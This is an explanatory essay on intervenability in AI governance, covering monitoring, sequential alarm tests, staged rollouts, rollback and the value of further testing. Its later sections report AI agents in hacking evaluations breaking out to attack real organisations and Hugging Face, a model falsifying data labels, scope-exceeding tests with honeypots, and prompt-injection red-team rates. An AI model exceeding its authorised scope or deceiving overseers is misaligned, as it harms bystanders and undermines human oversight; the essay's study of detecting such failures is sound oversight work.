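# Intervenability in AI governance: testing, threshold adjustment, rollback and retraining when evidence is uncertain

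## What intervenability means in AI governance

Intervenability is the capacity to modify, limit, reverse or stop an AI system, whether to respond to failures or to test the system's effects. It matters most to organisations that already run a system and are no longer sure they should.

Suppose an insurance company runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about claims. Before launch, staff tested it on a few thousand old questions, and it did well enough to go live. A year later, the company sells different policies, customers phrase their questions differently, and complaints have gone up. Staff rerun the original test and get the same score. The chatbot may be handling the new policies badly, the policies themselves may be worse, or the company may have made it easier to complain. The test score is consistent with all three explanations, and someone still has to decide whether to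 keep the chatbot running.

The company can learn more by changing something. It can send half of its customers to human staff for two weeks and compare the complaints, or it can restore last year's version of the chatbot. Either step also limits the damage if the chatbot is at fault. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, include both uses in their definition of intervenability, which requires that people be able to modify the system "to test causal claims and to respond to failures". This includes the capacity to disable a system, adjust its thresholds, return to an earlier version and run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions. They add that nobody can responsibly govern a system under uncertainty without this capacity. This strong claim seems about right for the chatbot, since a company that could change nothing could only watch the complaints and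 guess at their cause.

### The parts of a system and the actions open to its operator

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a training algorithm has adjusted until the model's outputs fit the training data. An AI system is what people use, and it consists of one or more models and the software around them. The DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen* (2025), guidance from the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, makes the same distinction. It matters in practice because an operator can change a system a good deal without changing the model inside it.

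Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during development. A developer who has kept a checkpoint can restore the model as it was when the checkpoint was saved.

Many systems also contain a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks or reroutes those it rates as harmful. It scores each case and acts when the score reaches the operating threshold, which the operator chooses. A false positive occurs when the classifier treats a harmless case as harmful. For example, a chatbot might refuse to tell a customer how to report a burglary because the question mentions a crime. A false negative occurs when the classifier misses a harmful case, such as a fraudster getting help with a fake receipt. For a given classifier, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error generally increases the other.

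An operator in doubt about a system can take five kinds of action:

- test further, which means gathering new evidence about how the system behaves;
- adjust a threshold, so that a classifier or other automated system acts more or less readily;
- roll back, replacing the running version with an earlier one;
- restrict or pause, by narrowing who may use the system and for what, or by ending access altogether (withdrawal);
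- retrain, changing the model's parameters by further training, from a small adjustment to a whole new training run.

Srivastava and Sah count testing as an intervention, although a test on a spare copy changes nothing for users. Testing is often the first thing an operator tries.

### Where the word comes from

"Intervenability" translates the German *Intervenierbarkeit*, and the concept began in data protection. Security engineers had long worked with three goals for computer systems: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Rost (2010), in *Die Neuen Schutzziele*, a talk from the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein, dates three further goals to the summer of 2009: transparency, unlinkability (keeping data from different contexts apart) and intervenability. For Rost, intervenability meant that organisations must design their procedures so that the people affected can effectively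 exercise their rights. For this, people needed a single point of contact, and organisations needed to keep processes separable so that one person's intervention would not disturb the whole system.

The main European statement came a few years later in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015), a report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It extends intervenability to all ongoing or planned processing of privacy-relevant data, to allow corrective measures and counterbalances. Intervenability is primarily for the people whose data is processed, but the organisation responsible must also be able to influence or stop the processing at any time, for instance when a contractor does the work.

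Almost none of this is about finding things out. The one small exception is in *Privacy Protection Goals and Their Implications for eID Systems* (Zwingelberg and Hansen, 2012), which gives the example of stopping a running process "to avoid further harm or allow investigation". Allowing investigation is close to the second purpose in the 2026 definition.

Engineers wrote little about intervenability, and *The Art of Intervenability for Privacy Engineering* (Hansen, 2015) gives reasons that still apply to AI. Intervenability is hard to formalise and measure. It needs a running system with clear responsibilities, so a prototype is not enough, and the obstacle is often not technical. One of Hansen's examples is a home fitted with cameras and sensors that raise an alarm when the resident falls. The resident could not turn them off. An off switch would have been easy to build, but it was left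 out because it would have shifted the liability.

Data protection authorities now apply the goal of intervenability directly to AI. Under the DSK's guidance, the responsible organisation must be able to intervene at any time, from data collection to deletion, to honour people's rights, carry out official orders and repair breaches. This can require changing the model itself. If a model contains data that someone has a right to have erased, the developer must generally train a new model without the data, or train the existing one further until the data are demonstrably gone. Filtering the outputs is only a stopgap.

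In human-centred design, "intervenability" has a narrower meaning. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses it for an exceptional, temporary change that a user makes to an automated process, which afterwards resumes. For example, a driver might pause automatic parking while a group of small children walks past, then let it continue. Truck brake assistants can brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway close in front, so some drivers switch the assistant off and occasionally forget to switch it on again. Herrmann would give them a button that suspends the assistant for a set time.

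Herrmann distinguishes intervention from the emergency stop, which ends the process, and from reconfiguration, which permanently changes the system and includes further training. AI governance counts retraining and permanent withdrawal as interventions, though Herrmann's definition excludes both. In AI governance, the organisation that runs the system, or an authority above it, usually intervenes and decides about the system as a whole, while Herrmann's user intervenes in one parking manoeuvre or one order of goods.

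The two senses overlap when an intervention serves as an experiment. Herrmann describes a plant operator who receives an automated warning that a pump is about to fail. The operator may leave the pump running, with a spare at hand, to find out whether the warning was right. Or she may raise the alarm threshold and check old cases to see whether the system would still have given the warnings that proved correct. An organisation unsure about its chatbot reasons in the same way.

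### The evidence framework of 2026

Srivastava and Sah start from a complaint about current practice. Organisations, they argue, often lack the evidence to decide with confidence whether an AI system is fit to operate, and equally whether it is worth what it costs. They call this the evaluability gap. Evaluability is the capability of a system to generate, maintain and renew enough evidence for such decisions, and they write it as a function of six properties:

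Evaluability = f(O, A, I, V, C, T)

The letters stand for observability, attributability, intervenability, verifiability, calibration and temporal validity. The function f is not specified, except that improving one property must never lower the result, and strength in one property cannot fully make up for a serious weakness in another. The table applies the six properties to the insurer's chatbot.

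| Property | Question | For the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | What happened? | The company keeps the conversations and the complaints that followed |
| Attributability | Did the AI system cause it? | The company can compare customers who used the chatbot with similar customers who did not |
| Verifiability | Can others trust the evidence? | An outside auditor can repeat the analysis from stored records |
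| Calibration | How confident should anyone be? | When staff are 90% sure of something, they turn out right about nine times in ten |
| Temporal validity | Does the evidence still apply? | The test questions resemble what customers ask today |
| Intervenability | What can people do when an answer is in doubt? | The company can divert customers, restore an earlier version or switch the chatbot off |

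Srivastava and Sah arrange the properties as a cycle. Five of the questions concern the evidence. Evidence ages, so the answer to one of them eventually becomes uncertain. Someone then intervenes, which produces new observations to which the same questions apply. At the insurer, the weak point is attributability, because nobody knows whether the chatbot caused the complaints. Diverting half of the customers creates the missing comparison.

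The framework also contains a rule for decisions. Let D be a governance decision, such as "keep the chatbot running", and let E be the available evidence. Conf(D|E) is the confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the evidence warrants the decision. The standard of evidence, τ(D), is the level that this confidence must exceed:

Take D if and only if Conf(D|E) > τ(D)

The standard depends on how much is at stake and which mistake would be worse. It is high where human safety depends on the system and lower for a minor new feature. Srivastava and Sah prescribe no values, but they insist that organisations set the standard in advance. This is probably the most useful part of the rule, because a company that looks at the results first can usually find a standard that those results meet. Suppose the insurer had set the standard at 0.9 and its evidence now supports only 0.7. The decision to keep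 the chatbot running then lacks warrant, and the insurer can collect more evidence, defer the decision or add safeguards. The rule tests whether a single decision is warranted, so it does not determine which of the five actions to take.

Srivastava and Sah call τ a threshold, which can be confusing because the word has two other meanings. τ is the standard of evidence that decision-makers use. An operating threshold is a setting inside a system. A capability threshold, a term from AI developers' safety policies and some laws, is a level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards.

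Srivastava and Sah compare Conf(D|E) to "guilty beyond reasonable doubt", which describes how good the evidence is, not the odds that the accused did it. Conf(D|E) is likewise not the probability that the system is safe. They allow several ways of computing it, including Bayesian probability and structured expert judgement, and the legal comparison fits some of these better than others. Whatever the method, the number must be calibrated. They imagine two organisations that both report 95% confidence in their decisions, where one is right 95% of the time and the other 65%. The difference is plain over hundreds of decisions, but a company that makes one or two such decisions a year would wait a very long time to learn which it resembles.

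### Two hospitals with the same model

The best argument for the framework is an example in which two hospitals use the same diagnostic AI system and both report that it is 94% accurate on their patients. Hospital A randomised where the system was introduced first and could compare the results with the earlier standard of care. It logs every time a clinician overrides the system, monitors whether the system's stated confidence still matches its accuracy, and keeps records that an outsider can audit. Hospital B had no planned rollout. Clinicians there use the system where they find it helpful, nobody systematically records overrides, and there is no comparison group.

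Srivastava and Sah conclude that Hospital A can defend a decision to deploy and Hospital B cannot, although the observed performance is identical. Their general proposition is that two systems can show the same outcomes and still call for different decisions because the evidence behind the outcomes differs.

Hospital B doesn't know how accurate its clinicians would have been without the system. If they would have diagnosed 94% of the same cases correctly on their own, the system adds nothing to accuracy. If they would have diagnosed 85% correctly and now follow the system, it prevents about nine wrong diagnoses in every hundred. Hospital B's figure of 94% is compatible with both. It may also overstate the system's accuracy, since clinicians who choose when to use a tool may choose the easier cases. Only a comparison with similar patients diagnosed without the system can separate these possibilities,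 and that requires someone to control who receives the system. Hospital A used that control when it introduced the system.

The example does not isolate intervenability, because Hospital A is also better at logging, monitoring and record-keeping. Hospital B could still intervene, for example by withholding the system from a random half of its cases next month. But it can no longer make a comparison with care as it was before the system arrived, and the longer its clinicians work with the system, the less their unaided work will resemble that earlier care.

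Hospital A's randomised rollout is also in some tension with the rest of the framework. Srivastava and Sah separate decisions about whether a system may operate from decisions about whether it deserves further money. They say the first kind rests largely on stress tests and checks against a specification, and the second on causal comparisons. They also write that A/B testing a safety claim is rarely meaningful. Yet the hospital's rollout supports a decision to deploy. The example seems the better guide, because wrong diagnoses and wrongly refused customers are common enough to measure, although an A/B test is useless or worse for a rare catastrophe.

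### Limits of the framework

Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the framework is conceptual and that they have not checked it against the results of governance decisions in real organisations. So nobody has shown that organisations with all six properties decide better than those without them. The framework also has no method for combining different kinds of evidence into one value of Conf(D|E). The insurer's chatbot, for example, might be accurate, slightly unfair to older customers and very cheap, and all three findings bear on whether to keep it. Srivastava and Sah call how to combine such evidence the most important theoretical question still open.

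The framework does not cover manipulated evidence, which is the more serious gap, at least for safety. Its rule takes E as given. If the team that runs the chatbot also decides which conversations count as complaints, it can raise the apparent confidence without improving the chatbot's answers. Srivastava and Sah point to remedies from financial auditing, such as protected data channels, independent cross-checks and penalties for misreporting, and leave open how these would work for AI.

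## How evidence about an AI system becomes uncertain, and when to respond

Evidence that nobody has manipulated can still stop supporting a decision. It may become outdated as the system's environment changes, or it may describe an earlier version because someone has since changed the system. Two sources may also conflict, or an incident may show that an assumption behind the evidence was false.

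### Four ways evidence weakens

Drift is change over time in a system's inputs, users or surroundings that makes earlier evidence less applicable. Mortgage lenders, for example, use models to score each loan by how likely the borrower is to repay it early, usually by refinancing. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, froze such a model in 2015 and applied it to real American mortgages from January 2016, at 20,000 loans a month. In April 2018 Xu's monitor signalled that the link between the scores and early repayment had weakened, although the model had not changed.

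This kind of drift is easy to confuse with a change in volume. When interest rates fall, early repayments might double from 300 to 600 a month. The model's forecasts will then be far too low, even if it still ranks the loans as well as before. Xu's method therefore takes each month's total as given and uses only which borrowers repaid early. If high-scoring loans still make up the expected share of the total, the lender can correct the overall level of the forecasts and keep the model.

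A change to an AI system can immediately make earlier evidence about it obsolete. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant, in 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort to shorten long waits. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made its code worse. All three changes were in the software around the models, so an evaluation of Claude Code from February no longer described the product people were using.

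The same episode shows how sources of evidence can conflict. Users complained from early March, but the company's staff and evaluations could not reproduce the problems at first. Each change affected different users at different times, and the complaints looked much like ordinary negative feedback. Weeks of internal tests had also found nothing wrong with the April instruction. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar case from the year before, in which infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers and the company's evaluations did not capture what users were reporting. Good metrics can also conflict with expert doubts, as they did before OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update. In such cases it seems wrong to favor the more precise measurement automatically, because it may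 precisely measure something other than what people are complaining about.

An incident can also show that earlier evidence was less reliable than it seemed. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in simulated networks, and for months it wrongly assumed that some of these were sealed off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In July the company searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had gained access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It later found a fourth, from January. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the first search had relied on an AI agent that missed the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and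 found no further case as severe.

### How fast confidence falls

Srivastava and Sah offer a formula for ageing evidence, which they call illustrative:

Conf(D|E(t)) ≈ Conf₀ · e^(−λ(t − t₀))

Conf₀ is the confidence at time t₀, when the evidence was fresh, and λ is the rate of decay. Suppose a hospital starts with a confidence of 0.95 in its decision to use a diagnostic tool, its standard of evidence is 0.80, and λ is 0.02 per week. Confidence falls to 0.80 after ln(0.95/0.80)/0.02 weeks, or about 8.6 weeks. The hospital should renew its evidence before then.

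The formula does not quite match the theory behind it. Srivastava and Sah write that without renewal, confidence falls towards Conf(D|∅), the confidence people would have with no evidence, but in the formula it falls to zero. If the no-evidence level is 0.5, the formula should be 0.5 + 0.45 · e^(−λt), with t counted from the start. At the same rate of decay, the same hospital then has 20.3 weeks, more than twice as long as under the original formula.

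The right version depends on what the number means. Srivastava and Sah favour a legal comparison, in which a decision without evidence has no warrant, so zero seems the natural floor. A Bayesian would start from a prior belief, perhaps based on how similar tools have performed elsewhere, and this could be 0.5 or another value. A hospital therefore has to choose a floor before it can compute a review date, and it also needs a value for λ, which Srivastava and Sah don't provide. They suggest that a stable classifier might keep its warrant for years and an autonomous agent in a shifting market for only weeks. Their advice to base review dates on the measured rate of decay instead of the calendar is sensible, but few organisations are likely to have measured that rate.

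The smooth curve is a bigger problem than the floor. Srivastava and Sah concede in a footnote that real decay is often discontinuous. In the hospital example, the formula lowers confidence by less than 0.003 in the first day, but when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, evidence about the old default lost much of its relevance in one day. With the open internet connection, confidence did not decline until someone looked, and then it collapsed. A decay curve can help schedule routine reviews, but a new version, a new group of users or an incident should prompt a review whatever the date.

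### Monitoring, step by step

Organisations monitor their AI systems to learn when evidence about them is out of date. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the American standards institute NIST, reviews current practice, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants agreed that monitoring after release is necessary, but validated methods are still scarce. The review lists detecting drift among the challenges and how often to monitor among the open questions.

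A monitor needs a signal, a baseline, an alarm rule and a person who responds. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) built a very cheap monitor to check whether companies that sell access to language models change them without notice. They tracked 189 endpoints, the addresses where customers send requests, for more than four months.

They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour and used as their signal the probabilities that the model gave to the possible first words, or pieces of words, of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed. To set a baseline, they compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24 and tracked how much this difference normally varied. Their rule raised an alarm when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. Since each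 window covers a day, a change shows up most clearly about a day after it happens.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Monitoring an endpoint this way costs about $0.14 a year at the prices of one OpenAI model, compared with $332 for running a short algebra test every hour. But nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were false alarms. When the researchers asked, two providers did not answer and two declined to give details. The method also cannot show whether a change is an improvement or a deterioration. Chauvin and colleagues propose it as a first check that triggers a more thorough investigation, which seems the right use for it.

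In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace reveal these probabilities. For the rest, they look for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to come first in the model's reply. A tiny change to the model can then change which word comes first, which is visible in the reply itself.

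The person responsible for responding can be the weakest part of the process. The Chauvin team could only write letters. An operator can do much more, but only if someone has the authority to act and uses it. At OpenAI, a training run once continued despite an alert. Some monitors act while an answer is being generated, when waiting for a person may take too long. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) raises an alarm as soon as a safety score drops below a set value. The alarm can halt the answer or pass the case to a stronger checker or a human.

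### Why repeated checks mislead

Suppose the insurer tests its chatbot every day and raises an alarm whenever the result would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. The risk of a false alarm on any one day is 5%. If the tests are independent and nothing is wrong with the chatbot, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% after two weeks and reaches 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) after 100 days.

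Retesting all the data collected so far each day does not solve this. The results are then correlated, so false alarms still accumulate, only more slowly. As *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains, an ordinary p-value assumes that the tester fixed the sample size in advance, and looking early breaks that assumption. The insurer could decide on exactly 100 tests and use a level of 0.05% for each, which would keep the total risk of a false alarm below 5% but leave no allowance for a test on day 101.

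### Tests that stay valid at any time

Statisticians have developed sequential tests that an operator can check as often as it likes. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) explain them in *WATCH* as a form of betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair and the gambler cannot expect to get richer. The chance that the gambler's money ever reaches c units is then at most 1/c. To keep the risk of a false alarm at or below α, the operator raises the alarm when the money reaches 1/α units, which is 20 units for α = 5%.

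For the chatbot, suppose 10% of conversations normally lead to a complaint and the company fears that the rate has risen to 20%. A complaint is twice as likely under the higher rate, so each one multiplies the evidence by 2. Each conversation without a complaint multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Three complaints in ten conversations bring the evidence from 1 to about 3.5, still far below the 20 needed to raise an alarm. If the true rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89, which is 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. Staff can check the evidence after every conversation for years, and the risk of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

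This method detects problems more slowly than a rule that triggers an alarm on the first suspicious day. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives a simple approximation for the number of observations needed, which is the logarithm of the alarm level divided by the average evidence gained per observation. With a gain of 0.05 per observation and a 1% false-alarm risk, detection takes ln(100)/0.05, or about 92 observations. Accepting a 5% risk would cut this to about 60.

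By the same formula, the insurer would need about 70 conversations to detect a complaint rate of 20%. If the rate had risen only to 15%, it would need nearly 800. At 12%, the evidence would tend to shrink and the test might never raise an alarm, because the insurer bet on a rise to 20%. Spreading the bets over several possible rates reduces this problem but makes the test somewhat slower.

Xu's mortgage monitor belongs to this family, and its two tests gave different results. One test checks whether the link between scores and repayments has changed at all, and it raised an alarm in April 2018. In Xu's simulations with no change, this test raised a false alarm in fewer than 2% of runs over the same 116 months, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The other test checks whether the link has fallen below a minimum fixed beforehand, and it never raised an alarm. The model had probably changed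 but was still acceptable by Xu's standard. A lender who ran only the first test might have replaced it unnecessarily.

### How long detection takes

With real data, nobody knows exactly when a change began, so researchers measure detection delay by creating the change themselves. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this with a small language model that answered questions from five benchmarks, including medical exams. From step 200, they mixed in questions it could not answer. The model's average error since the start exceeded the tolerated limit at step 280.

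Because correct answers were assumed to be expensive to obtain, the monitor received only one question with the correct answer and 15 without at each step. A second AI model supplied the missing answers, and the monitor used the verified answers to correct for that model's mistakes. For example, suppose the second model's answers imply that the monitored system has an error rate of 12% on the unverified questions. On the verified questions, they imply a rate of 10%, but the true rate is 15%. The monitor adds the 5-point difference to 12% and estimates an error rate of 17%. It raises an alarm when a cautious low estimate of the current error rate exceeds a cautious high estimate of the original rate plus the tolerated increase.

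This monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for one that used only the verified answers. This cut the delay after the limit was crossed from 250 steps to 220, a fairly modest gain for 15 extra questions at every step. With a stronger second model, the alarm came at about step 450. In a separate check without a harmful change, false alarms stayed below the 15% target throughout. The default setting in the experiments allowed false alarms in up to a quarter of runs. An operator who wanted a false alarm rate of 5% would have to wait longer for a real alarm.

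Zhang and colleagues average over the system's whole history because they want to detect lasting deterioration, and this causes part of the delay. Suppose a system's error rate jumps from 10% to 30% and the tolerated average is 15%. If the jump comes after 200 steps at 10%, the average passes the limit 67 steps later. If it comes after 2,000 steps, the average takes 667 steps to pass the limit, even with perfect measurement. Because a sudden failure takes longer to detect after a long good record, an operator who worries about such failures should also track the error rate over a recent window.

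### When outcomes arrive late or never

All of these tests require the outcomes of cases. A mortgage lender knows within the month who has repaid early, but a hospital may wait three months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. If its tool reads 40 scans a day, it will have read 3,600 before the first outcome arrives and the test can begin to accumulate evidence. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) points to methods that allow for delayed outcomes and others that request expert judgements on selected cases. Paying doctors to review a few scans every week is probably the more useful option for the hospital, since no statistical method can make the outcomes arrive sooner.

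Some outcomes never become known, and those that do may be unrepresentative. The insurer hears from customers who complain, but a customer who believed a wrong answer and gave up on a valid claim may never contact it again. The correction that Zhang and colleagues use would not work here, because it requires verified cases that resemble the unverified ones. The insurer would do better to have staff check 50 randomly chosen conversations each week.

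Monitoring only a system's inputs can mislead, even though they are free and available immediately. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults come to the hospital, the inputs change, but the tool may work as well as ever because sepsis is easy to predict in young adults. If a new microbe makes children much sicker, the patients' ages stay the same but the predictions become wrong. A monitor that checks only inputs would raise a needless alarm in the first case and miss the problem in the second. *WATCH* therefore combines an input monitor with one that includes outcomes. If the outcome monitor raises an alarm and the inputs haven't shifted, this suggests that the illness itself now behaves differently, in which case the hospital needs new training data.

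### When an alarm justifies a response

The guarantees against false alarms depend on assumptions that real data often break. If a storm damages hundreds of houses, the insurer will receive many related claims and complaints at once, and the evidence can pass 20 even though the chatbot has not gotten worse. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested such alarms on real streams of forecasts. One family of detectors fired in all 135 runs, at every threshold tried. Most of the harm came from the automatic response to the alarms. The paper recommends counting how often a monitor fires on data where nothing is wrong before deploying it, and notes that existing methods do not limit the harm from responding to a false alarm.

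An alarm is best treated as one more piece of evidence, and each response as a separate decision with its own standard. A weekly false alarm is tolerable if it only takes an hour of an analyst's time, but not if it switches off a hospital's diagnostic tool. The same monitor can therefore have a low threshold for starting an inquiry and a much higher one for changing the system.

Waiting for strong evidence makes less sense when the possible harm is severe and stopping causes little disruption. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first transcripts that suggested internet access, and identified the three incidents only the next day.

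## Further testing

Further testing is often the first response to an alarm, but it takes staff time and computing power. A faulty system may also continue to do harm during the testing, and some tests are themselves dangerous.

### Five kinds of test and who bears the risk

An offline evaluation runs the system on stored or invented cases, away from users. It is easy to repeat and puts nobody at risk as long as the test environment is sealed. Its most common weakness is that the cases no longer resemble real use, which is how the insurer's chatbot could keep its old score while complaints rose.

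Replaying recent work narrows this gap. Before releasing its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had earlier given to Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers removed the last step of each conversation and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce a new one, while another AI model simulated the software tools' replies. An automated monitor then flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Both models faced the same tasks, so easier work cannot explain Astra's lower number. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour.

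In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers search for inputs that make the system fail. This shows how well a system resists deliberate attempts to make it fail, not how often it fails in ordinary use. Gray Swan, a security company, tried 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the models had to read. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. An insurer could use these figures to choose between the models, but not to predict how many of its customers' conversations will go wrong.

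Adversarial tests of AI agents can also harm outsiders. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models involved, adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what internet use was allowed. OpenAI later confirmed that models in one of its own tests had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, earlier that month. A sealed simulation would have protected these bystanders, but a model may detect that it is in a simulation.

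An operator can also run a new version alongside the old one without using its results, which engineers call shadow running. At a hospital that reads 40 scans a day, both versions would read the same scans, but clinicians would see only the old version's results. After a month, the hospital would have 1,200 pairs of readings, and if the versions disagreed on 5% of them, a doctor would have 60 scans to review. The new version's mistakes would not affect patients during the test, but the old version's still could. The hospital would not find errors that both versions make or learn how clinicians respond to the new one. An agent cannot send emails or edit files unseen, so someone has to simulate the consequences, as OpenAI did with the Codex tasks.

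A staged rollout releases the new version to a small share of real users first. OpenAI did this with Astra, which went to a limited set of organisations on launch day and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small first stage limits the harm a fault can do, but it also limits the evidence collected. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will show up about once a day, but one that occurs once in 10 million will take almost three years to appear, on average. A stage of a few days can therefore catch only fairly common problems. The first users may also differ from those who come later.

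A randomised comparison, or A/B test, can show whether the new version caused a difference in results, but it gives half of the users the worse version. If a new chatbot raises the complaint rate from 10% to 15%, the insurer needs about 700 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. That means about 35 extra complaints, which most companies would accept. To detect a rise in serious failures from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 235,000 customers in each group, and about two dozen extra customers would suffer one. For harm of that kind, an operator should look for the problem offline first.

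### When a test is worth its price

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a system has a defect with probability 0.2. Keeping a defective system running causes a loss of 100, while rolling back causes a loss of 15 whether or not there is a defect. Without a test, the expected loss from continuing is 20, so the operator should roll back and accept the loss of 15.

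Suppose a test raises an alarm for 90% of defective systems (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of sound ones (its specificity). The operator rolls back after an alarm and otherwise continues.

| Defect? | Test result | Probability | Action | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Alarm | 0.18 | Roll back | 15 | 2.7 |
| Yes | Clear | 0.02 | Continue | 100 | 2.0 |
| No | Alarm | 0.08 | Roll back | 15 | 1.2 |
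| No | Clear | 0.72 | Continue | 0 | 0 |

The test reduces the expected loss from 15 to 5.9, so it is worth 9.1. Even a perfect test would be worth only 12, because the operator would still have to roll back in the one in five cases with a defect.

Waiting reduces this value. If the system stays in live use during the test and each week adds an expected harm of 2, the benefit is gone after 9.1/2, or about 4.5 weeks. A six-week test would then be worse than rolling back today, unless the operator withdraws the system during the test, which has drawbacks of its own.

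The operator will rarely know that the probability of a defect is exactly 0.2, but a rough estimate is enough. With the same costs, a two-week test is worth running for any probability between about 7% and 43%. Outside a wider range, even a free test is worthless, because no result would move the probability across 15%, the threshold above which the operator should roll back. If the probability starts at 1%, an alarm raises it only to about 8%, and the operator should still continue. If it starts at 70%, a clear result lowers it only to about 21%, and the operator should still roll back. Tests did change a decision in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope.

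Running a test a second time is usually worth much less than running it the first time. After one clear result in the example, the probability of a defect is 2.7%, and an independent repeat is worth only 0.6. About two days of waiting would cancel that benefit. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that applies a related idea to computing costs. It keeps running an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

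### What a clean result proves

Testers can easily read too much into a test with no failures. If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trials the bound is 1%, and for 30,000 it is 1 in 10,000. A service with a million conversations a day could pass 30,000 trials without a failure and still fail 100 times a day.

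The bound assumes that the tester notices every failure. None of the 54,218 replayed Codex tasks was flagged at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The rate of such actions is below about 1 in 18,000 if the monitor catches all of them, and below about 1 in 9,000 if it catches only half.

The trials must also resemble the use the operator cares about. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. This result puts the rate below about 1 in 6,700, but only for that task with that explanation. In the baseline version, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate more than ten times that upper bound.

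Repeated runs of one scenario also give less evidence than the same number of different scenarios. Suppose a tester writes 100 scenarios, runs each five times and sees no failures. Treating all 500 runs as independent trials gives a bound of 0.6%. But if the five runs of a scenario always turn out the same way, the tester has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%.

### The conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra

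OpenAI launched Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Part of its evidence was a new test, built after the Hugging Face incident, that measured how often a model given a very hard task went beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Later that month, AISI published a study in which Astra attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors did.

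OpenAI started from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models attack vulnerable software to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. It picked the hardest problems and planted a second flag in a service next to the assigned target, as a honeypot, or trap. Reaching this flag took effort, but less than solving the assigned problem. A well-behaved model should leave the service alone however often its legitimate attempts fail. Astra left it alone every time and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

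In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) simulated the conditions of AISI's July incident. They generated 100 scenarios in which a model worked on a hacking challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be open by accident. Most runs began with a summary of the failed work, as if the model had already spent hours on it. An AI model wrote the response to every command, so the tested model had no access to real systems.

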